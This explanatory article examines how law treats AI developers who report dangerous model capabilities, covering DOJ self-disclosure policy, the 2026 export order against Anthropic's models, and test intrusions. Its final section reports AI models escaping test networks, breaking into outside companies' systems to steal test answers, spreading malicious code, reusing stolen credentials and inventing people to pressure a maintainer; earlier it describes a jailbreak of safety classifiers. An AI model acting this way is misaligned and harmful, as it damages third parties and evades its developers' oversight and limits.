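# Reporting dangerous AI capabilities when no law has been broken

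## Why self-disclosure programs do not reach a dangerous capability

In voluntary self-disclosure, a company reports its own misconduct to an enforcement agency before the agency learns of it or the law requires the report. Agencies encourage these reports by promising leniency. The US Department of Justice promises that, in the best case, it will bring no charges, and companies have used its programs to report foreign bribery and illegal exports.

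When a developer tests a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, it may find that the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. Governments and software makers could use that information to prepare. But the developer has usually broken no law by making the discovery, so a program that forgives violations gives it no benefit for reporting, and the report may expose it to lawsuits, an investigation or an order to withdraw the model. Some proposals from legislators and researchers would require developers to report, and others would protect those that report in good faith.

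### Dangerous capabilities and how developers find them

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could materially help cause severe harm, whether or not anyone has used it that way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that many such capabilities are dual-use. For example, a model that can find flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them.

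Developers look for these abilities with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do and are often run before its release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper on the most capable general-purpose models, recommended running these tests during training and immediately after it, and gave designing new biochemical weapons as one example of an ability to test for. Testers define the behaviour that worries them, then try to draw it out of the model, often by acting as an adversary would (red-teaming). In a hacking evaluation, they might give the model a copy of a program, the tools to run it and a goal such as reading a protected file, then count how often it succeeds.

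A single success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because testers with more time or better tools may succeed later. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observed that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. They argued that wider access would reduce false negatives, where tests miss an ability the model has, but would also weaken security somewhat.

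*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) separates tests of what a model can do from tests of its propensity to cause harm. The paper's rule of thumb for capability is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses the model or that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. Under this rule, a model can be called dangerous before anyone has misused it.

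An incident is an event that has happened, such as a break-in to a company's network on a certain date. A near miss, in the ordinary safety sense, is also an event: it could have caused serious harm but did not. A capability is a property of the model and has no date or victim. Investigators and courts are used to asking who did what and when, and those questions mostly don't apply to a capability.

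Some developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the company considers further safety measures necessary. Three companies had published policies of this kind by the time *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* appeared. A test result that reaches a threshold leads to a documented management decision, but reaching the threshold is not in itself an offence.

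### The example finding

Suppose a developer has trained a new model but not yet released it. Its staff test the model on isolated, company-owned computers running widely used software that the company may lawfully examine. They instruct the model to break in, and it combines three flaws that nobody had recorded. The first gives it a foothold in a confined part of the system, the second lets it out of the confinement, and the third gives it control of the machine. A few specialists could do the same given enough time, but most attackers could not.

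The tests stay inside the closed network, no outsider has used the model, and nobody has suffered harm. The developer has made no false statement about the model, and no law yet requires it to tell anyone. (Had the model reached a stranger's computer, laws against unauthorised access might apply.)

The developer knows of particular flaws and can report them to the makers of the software, who can repair them. It also knows that the model has a general ability to find and combine flaws, which the repairs do not remove, since the model would presumably find others in the next program. Governments would want to hear about this ability early, because it affects how quickly hospitals or power companies need to update their systems and is a hint that other developers' models may soon reach the same level. But the ability is more awkward for the developer to report than the flaws, because it concerns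 the product the company hopes to sell.

### The Justice Department's policy of March 2026

On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department issued its Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy, the first to cover corporate criminal cases across the whole Department, except antitrust offences, which keep their own leniency program. The Department traced the approach to a 2016 Criminal Division policy and said the new policy supersedes the policies of individual divisions and US Attorney's Offices. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, found the wording quite similar to the Criminal Division's policy of May 2025, with "Department" in place of "Criminal Division".

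The first stated purpose of the Department of Justice's corporate enforcement policy is to "drive early, voluntary self-disclosure of criminal conduct", according to the National Law Review's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026). The main reward, set out in Part I, is that the Department "will decline to prosecute a company for criminal conduct", as quoted in *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. To qualify, the company must have voluntarily disclosed the misconduct to a criminal component of the Department, cooperated fully with the investigation, and remedied the misconduct in a timely and appropriate way, and there must be no aggravating circumstances.

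This outcome is a declination, a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges they could have brought. The company must still hand over the proceeds of the misconduct and compensate its victims, according to the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, a summary updated in July 2026. Aggravating circumstances include the seriousness of the offence, how widespread it was in the company, the severity of the harm and a record of similar misconduct, but prosecutors may decline to charge even when some of these are present.

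Cooperation and remediation are demanding. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* of May 2025, on which the current policy is modelled, requires a cooperating company to disclose all relevant facts that are not legally privileged, including those about every individual responsible, and to make employees available for interviews. To remedy the misconduct, the company must analyse its root causes, run an effective compliance program and discipline the people at fault.

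Part II covers "near miss" cases, in which a company disclosed misconduct in good faith but just failed to qualify, for instance because the Department already knew of it. It also covers companies that disclosed properly but whose case has aggravating circumstances. In either case, if the company has cooperated and remedied the misconduct, the Department will normally offer a non-prosecution agreement, under which it files no charges as long as the company keeps to the terms. The agreement should last less than three years and involve no independent monitor, and the fine is reduced by 50 to 75 percent from the low end of the range in the federal Sentencing Guidelines. The 2025 version fixed the reduction at 75 percent, so Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes the change as a possible loss for companies. Under Part III, which covers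 everyone else, prosecutors choose the outcome and can reduce the fine by at most 50 percent.

Two export cases from 2026 illustrate the difference between the first two parts. On 17 June the Department declined to prosecute the German engineering company Bosch over shipments to the Chinese company Huawei, as described in Fox Rothschild's *DOJ's Corporate Enforcement Policy Is Tested and Shows Self-Disclosure Works*. Bosch's disclosure counted as timely even though its internal investigation was still under way. Extreme Networks, which makes networking equipment, had a Russian subsidiary that filled 11 orders destined for a Russian weapons manufacturer. The company disclosed this only days before a journalist published the story. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), the Department considered this too late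 for a declination. In October Extreme Networks received a non-prosecution agreement with a criminal fine of about $488,000 and forfeiture of the same amount.

The Sentencing Guidelines, which judges consult when they fine a convicted company, offer a separate credit for self-reporting. Section 8C2.5(g)(1) takes five points off the culpability score that helps set the fine if the company promptly reported the offence, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility. The credit applies only to convicted companies, so a company that has committed no offence cannot receive it.

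### The example finding under the policy

The law firm Davis Polk lists six requirements a report must meet to count as a voluntary self-disclosure. The example finding trivially meets some of them, and others do not apply to it.

| Requirement | The example finding |
|---|---|
| The company discloses in good faith | Met |
| It discloses to the appropriate part of the Department | Unclear: the Department's criminal components handle crimes, and the finding is not a crime |
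| The Department did not already know of the misconduct | Not met: there is no misconduct |
| The company had no existing obligation to disclose the conduct to the Department | Met |
| The disclosure comes before an imminent threat of disclosure or of a government investigation | Met, although there is no offence to investigate |
| The disclosure comes reasonably soon after the company learns of the misconduct | Cannot apply: the clock never starts |

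The remaining conditions of Part I also fit poorly. Full cooperation means helping an investigation and identifying the people responsible for the misconduct, but the only people a developer could identify are the staff who ran a lawful test. Remediation calls for discipline and a root-cause analysis, whereas a developer worried about its model's hacking ability would want to take steps such as restricting who may use the model or giving software makers time to repair flaws the model could exploit. The condition that there be no aggravating circumstances is met, but only because there is no offence.

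Even if prosecutors waived every condition, they would have no reward to give. In the November 2024 version of its policy, since superseded, the Department of Justice's Criminal Division defined a declination as a case that prosecutors would have pursued if not for the company's disclosure, cooperation, remediation and payment. A case they would have dropped anyway did not count. The example finding would never have become a case. Part II does not help either, because a discount on a fine is worth nothing to a company that faces no fine, and the finding is not a "near miss" as the Department uses the term.

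Two possible ways around this would help little. The first is the Department's invitation, in the May 2025 text, to disclose "potential wrongdoing" before an internal investigation is complete. A developer unsure whether its tests were lawful could use it, but it would be reporting a doubt about the tests, and the model's ability would come up only as background. The second is the prosecutors' general discretion. Crowell's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) points to new wording that preserves their freedom to decline cases outside the policy, usually without publicity or repayment. That freedom helps only a company that prosecutors could charge.

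The Department has since addressed AI companies directly, but this has not changed the result. In November 2026 it announced a task force that coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). On 3 December it announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use what the administration calls "super intelligence" (Department of Justice, 2026). In the nine-page memo, the Department disclaims any role as a "general regulator" of AI and creates no new legal regime (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It does expect companies to have rigorous internal controls and to detect and fix problems quickly. A developer therefore has some reason to test its models and act on the results, because prosecutors may examine its controls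 if a crime later comes to light. The guidance gives it much less reason to tell the government about a finding when there is no sign of a crime.

### When a finding turns into a violation

A developer may break the law if it lies about what its tests found. Falsely telling investors that the tests found no serious hacking ability may be securities fraud, and telling customers the same may be a deceptive business practice. Knowingly giving a federal official a false answer on a material point can be a crime in itself. Silence is usually safer than a lie, but a half-truth can count as a lie. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure omissions do not violate the main securities-fraud rule on misleading statements, but misleading half-truths can. A company that says nothing about its model's hacking ability is therefore in a better legal position than one that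 describes the model's safety at length and leaves out the worst result.

A developer can also commit a violation by failing to report such a finding when a statute requires it to, even though the finding itself is not a violation. The Justice Department's policy would still help only if the failure were a federal crime, and many reporting duties carry civil penalties instead. Under the 2024 version of the policy, any existing obligation to disclose the misconduct disqualified a company from credit. Since 2025, only an obligation to disclose it to the Justice Department does, so a duty to report to a state agency should not by itself rule out credit.

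The third is the handling of information. US export controls cover some technical data as well as goods, and a company may need a licence to send such data abroad or even to show it to a foreign employee in the United States. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design can be restricted from the moment it comes into existence, whoever produces it, so the transcript of a successful test might contain material that the testers may not freely store or send. Cleary Gottlieb's *NSD Flags Its Role as the Front Door* (2026) describes a notice of 30 March asking companies to report criminal breaches of export-control and other national security laws directly to the Department's National Security Division. A developer that had unlawfully sent controlled data abroad could seek a declination there on the same terms as Bosch. The declination would cover the data transfer but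 would not change what the model can do.

### What a developer risks by reporting

Reporting carries risks even for companies that have something to gain from it. Entertainment Law & Finance (2023), a legal newsletter, listed a sharp fall in the share price, shareholder suits and bad publicity among the possible results of going to the Justice Department. A company with a crime to report can weigh these risks against a declination, but the developer in the example would gain only goodwill and perhaps some technical help from the government.

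Lawyers are likely to warn first that the report could become evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Suppose the developer releases the model and a criminal later uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues for negligence, it will have to show, roughly, that the harm was foreseeable and that the developer did not take reasonable care. A dated letter to the government describing exactly this ability would be strong evidence of foreseeability. The added risk is easy to overstate, because the test records exist whether or not the developer reports, and the hospital's lawyers can demand them before trial. A report that also describes precautions may help the developer show that it took care. Still, the letter summarizes the danger plainly for outside readers, and a cautious lawyer may prefer that no such document exist.

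The same caution can discourage testing. A developer that never tests a model for hacking ability has no finding to explain, although a court may still hold it responsible for risks it should have known about.

An agency that receives the report may also ask questions, such as whether the company's earlier public statements about the model were accurate. The Justice Department's policy gives no protection against civil inquiries, even in cases of real misconduct. Crowell notes that it does not apply to the Department's own Civil Division, the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Officials may press the developer to delay the release or withdraw the model, while a rival that tested less, or said less, goes ahead. A report detailed enough to be useful may also describe the tests, the model's methods and some unrepaired flaws. A leak would give competitors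 information about the product and show attackers where to look for weaknesses.

### Legal tools that answer these risks

Lawmakers can make reporting safer in several ways. One is confidentiality, which bars the agency from publishing the report or sharing it beyond a defined group, and usually exempts the report from freedom-of-information requests. This limits publicity and reduces the risk of leaks, but the agency can still act on what it reads.

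Legal privilege lets a company withhold legal advice, and much of the material its lawyers prepare for litigation, from opponents in court. A company that voluntarily gives such a document to the government generally loses the privilege against everyone else as well. A statute can preserve the privilege by providing that a submission does not waive it. The Justice Department's May 2025 text has a similar effect, because it states that a company need not waive privilege to earn leniency. Preserving privilege gives the example finding only modest protection, because engineers' test results are mostly not legal advice.

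A use restriction bars anyone from using the report as evidence against the company that filed it, but facts proved from other sources remain admissible. In the hospital's lawsuit, the jury would not see the developer's letter to the government, but it could see the test logs if the hospital obtained them independently. The restriction removes the legal risk that reporting adds, without changing the developer's underlying responsibility.

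Conditional immunity goes further by protecting the reporter from a penalty or a lawsuit, but only while the reporter meets set conditions such as good faith and promptness. A safe harbour is the wider term for any rule that protects a party from specified liability if it meets stated conditions, which may be unrelated to reporting. For instance, a law might shield a developer that follows an approved safety standard. An order to delay or withdraw a model is neither a penalty nor a lawsuit in the usual sense, so none of these protections would prevent one unless the statute also limited the agency's power to issue it.

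Immunity is harder to design for a capability than for a violation. The developer in the example has broken no law, but it fears being sued over harm that has not yet happened. Broad immunity from such a lawsuit would also protect a company that reported the capability and then released the model without safeguards. A legislature can avoid this by protecting only the report, as a use restriction does, or by making immunity depend on what the developer does with the model afterwards. The second approach requires someone to decide which precautions are good enough.

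## Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, April to June 2026

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that its newest model could break into widely used software, a finding much like the one in the example. No US statute protected a company that made such an announcement. Two months later the government barred foreign nationals from using two successor models, and Anthropic had to shut both down for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon about a different problem, and the two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. Even so, other developers could easily conclude that they should keep quiet about what their tests find.

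### The April disclosure

On 7 April Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had trained but not released. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn ordinary user access into complete control of the machine.

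*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into exploits (working methods of attack) and join these into complete attacks. The paper gives this ability as one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release the model generally.

Anthropic dealt with the flaws and the ability separately. It reported flaws to the people who maintain the software and withheld the details until a repair was available. For many unrepaired flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the flaw but lets the company prove later what it knew. To limit the ability, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The program, called Project Glasswing, began with partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase,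 plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Anthropic also told governments about the model. It said it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At the time the company was fighting the government in court because the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), presented the meeting as a sign that relations were improving.

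### How large the jump was

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, since a company that calls its own product dangerously capable is also advertising it. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several hacking tests. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on 11 June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen exploitation benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked alike partly because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close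 to the maximum on the older tests.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations in May were 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had also brought in up to $100 million of free usage, so some of the rise may have come from more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI judged that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better.

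The evidence was therefore strongest for the ability that had worried Anthropic most. The review also concluded that wide access to such a model would probably force software makers to fix flaws much faster.

### Fable 5 and Amazon's report

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic said at the launch that it could probably not prevent all jailbreaks (techniques for getting around such safeguards), and that it aimed to make them either narrow or very expensive to find.

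The US government knew the launch was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials and the UK institute were among those who tested Fable's safeguards beforehand. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection.

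Trust between Anthropic and the administration was already weakening over Glasswing. Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations that would receive access, and the administration approved it. Officials then learned of about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic ended that company's access when asked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautions that the Post's story relied on anonymous sources and that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post.

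Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak while testing Fable and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did so that day. Herrera and Nolan reported that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

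The severity of the jailbreak is disputed. It led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, many weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model the company tried could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, saw Amazon's findings and said that the prompts supported ordinary defensive work (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)), though she had received the report from Anthropic.

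David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that neither Amazon nor the government shared Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor. His post, quoted in New Kerala's *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026), included no technical evidence.

### The order and its withdrawal

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its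 users' nationality, so by about ten that evening it had shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. Lutnick first eased the restriction on 26 June, when he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, and he kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

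On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity, DW reported from a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

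### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the main set of US export controls and usually changes the rules in public. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, with immediate effect. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export.

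Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

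Lawyers mainly doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) stay on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

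Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on a large number of the original model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like their source code.

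The order's breadth was also hard to justify. Section 744.22 applies to a few countries, including China and Russia, whereas Lutnick's letter covered citizens of every country. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing a risk, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires for new controls on emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

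*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. It argues that the weights fit the definition of technology well, and that some dangerous answers might fit it too, if they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled hacking tools. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, however, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A legal technology company that used Fable and has employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later. Even a strong legal argument would have been little help to Anthropic on the evening of 12 June, because the company risked criminal penalties if it kept the models running while a court decided.

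### Whether the government punished candour

Anthropic's openness probably influenced how officials understood Amazon's report. A way around a safeguard matters only if the capability it restricts is dangerous, and Anthropic had spent two months explaining that this one was. Sacks used this against the company, saying that it had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" in need of regulation and asking how a jailbreak of such a thing could fail to be serious. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Officials knew about that bar largely because Anthropic had told them. A developer that had said less about an equally capable model might have attracted less attention.

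The timing suggests that Anthropic's April announcement did not prompt the order. For nine weeks afterwards, the government placed no export control on Anthropic's models. It held talks with the company and approved a long list of organisations to receive Mythos Preview. The order came one day after Jassy's call, and Amazon's researchers could have found the jailbreak whatever Anthropic had published in April.

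Officials also say Anthropic could have avoided the order. They say they spent hours on Friday asking the company to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that Amodei refused. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to "fix or pause access, this would have never happened". Officials described the controls as a last resort, according to Politico reporting summarised in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

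A source at Anthropic described the day differently, saying that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and cited a "national security threat" without details. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reports that Amodei believed there had been a misunderstanding and argued on the calls that this narrow bypass posed less risk than a general one. In neither account did Anthropic agree to withdraw the models before the letter arrived. The accounts differ on how long officials spent asking and how much evidence they offered, and the four House members asked Lutnick about both.

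Hostility towards the company is another possible explanation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, although Sacks denied any link to earlier disputes. If hostility was the real reason, the government punished Anthropic for the quarrel over military uses, not for its candour. But the government soon asked OpenAI for restraint too, and in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. In September Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and explained that the company had done what the government asked (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)).

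On this evidence, the April disclosure made the order more likely, but Amazon's report and the failed talks on Friday caused it. Several facts that could change this judgement were still not public after the order ended. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns before the partial restoration, and in mid-July Spencer Fane said the specific terms of the company's commitments were undisclosed. It was also unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable at the White House's request, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Some reports said fear of Chinese access to Mythos was another motive, but Anthropic said officials never raised it.

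### Why immunity would not have prevented the order

Lutnick could have sent the same letter even if Congress had passed a law before April giving developers immunity from lawsuits over any dangerous capability they reported in good faith, and barring the use of their reports as evidence. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any law, and the penalties he threatened were for disobeying the order. Under section 744.22, the department can require a licence on the basis of a risk, without suing anyone or proving fault.

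Punishing a developer for reporting a risk is different from acting on the risk, although the developer may lose just as much either way. One test is whether the government would have done the same if it had learned of the risk from someone else. In June it did learn from someone else, which is good evidence that it was acting on the risk. But a company deciding whether to report will also consider how much it could lose. Anthropic lost its best models for 18 days, weeks after it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

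A law could specify what evidence the government needs to issue an order after a report, how long the developer has to respond and who reviews the decision. Forbidding the government to act on a report would defeat the purpose of reporting. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for something similar in an essay discussed by Rozenshtein. He argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation, and the FRONTIER Act's proposal for emergency orders came later.

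Such a law would also have to define the risk that justifies an order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two approaches. The government can ask whether a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools, or it can act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, even a common one. Anthropic defended Fable using the first approach, since weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. The second approach is also easier to administer.

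The developer in the example could not rely on Anthropic's defence. Its model does something that only a few specialists can do, so the finding would probably justify an order under either approach. The developer has no product on the market to withdraw, but an order could still bar its foreign employees from working on the model. The legal doubts about remote access would not protect employees who handle the weights directly, some of whom may be best able to build safeguards.

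## When the test itself may break the law: the 2026 test intrusions

The tests in the example finding stay inside a closed network, but several real tests in 2026 did not. Between July and September, four developers and a government institute disclosed that models under test had attacked outsiders' computers or online projects, in most cases successfully. An intrusion may be a crime, so it fits a self-disclosure program better than a dangerous capability does. But the developers probably lacked the intent that the main US hacking statute requires. The legal trouble that followed came from a consumer protection agency, state officials and private groups, and leniency from the Justice Department would not bind any of them.

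### The five cases

The testers wanted to measure the most a model could do, so they usually switched off the safeguards that block hacking in released products. A common test was the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, as Fortune (2026) reported. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model were taking a hacking test on a network without direct internet access. The models got out of that network through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion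 before the two companies made contact. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker, began notifying other services whose accounts the models had used, and deactivated the research model. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to assess how the models had behaved.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its hacking tests. It found three intrusions the next day. On 27 July it tried to contact the three affected organisations but at first reached only two. Neither of those two had noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic published an account on 30 July. After a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, the test machines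 had a live internet connection.

Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

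In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company's first search had missed some transcripts, which it found while gathering records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. By then Anthropic had notified everyone affected. It also revised its July explanation, which had treated the intrusions mainly as an operational failure by the people who set up the tests. The company now thought the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

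Meta and Google confirmed their cases after journalists had reported them. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service during a test by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the model had altered the victim's internal systems. In September, after a Wall Street Journal report, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, also during an Irregular test. Kerns (2026) wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly took no information from the companies.

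The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its test models internet access, so none of them had to escape. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted the other people affected. It found no resulting harm.

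### Intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law against hacking. Its broadest offence, section 1030(a)(2) of title 18, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds the authorisation they have, and obtains information by doing so. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Hugging Face had given nobody permission to enter its systems, and OpenAI's models took data from them. Opus 4.7 also entered a company's database without permission and took data. The hard part for a prosecutor would be showing that the developer acted intentionally.

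The 1984 version of the statute covered people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally". The Senate committee explained that it wanted to cover people who clearly meant to enter someone else's files, but not those who did so by mistake or through carelessness.

*United States v. Morris* (1991) shows that intentional unauthorised access to computers can be a crime even when the person did not mean to cause damage. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread across the early internet much faster than he expected and left many computers unusable. He argued that he had not meant to damage anything. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, and he had written his program to get into computers he had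 no right to use.

The developers aimed their models at practice machines. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew otherwise until the July review. Criminal law generally attributes to a company the intent of the employees who act for it, and no employee appears to have intended a model to enter a stranger's computer. On the published facts, the developers probably did not commit this offence. The Act's separate offences for damaging computers require either intentional access or intentional damage, so they raise much the same problem of intent.

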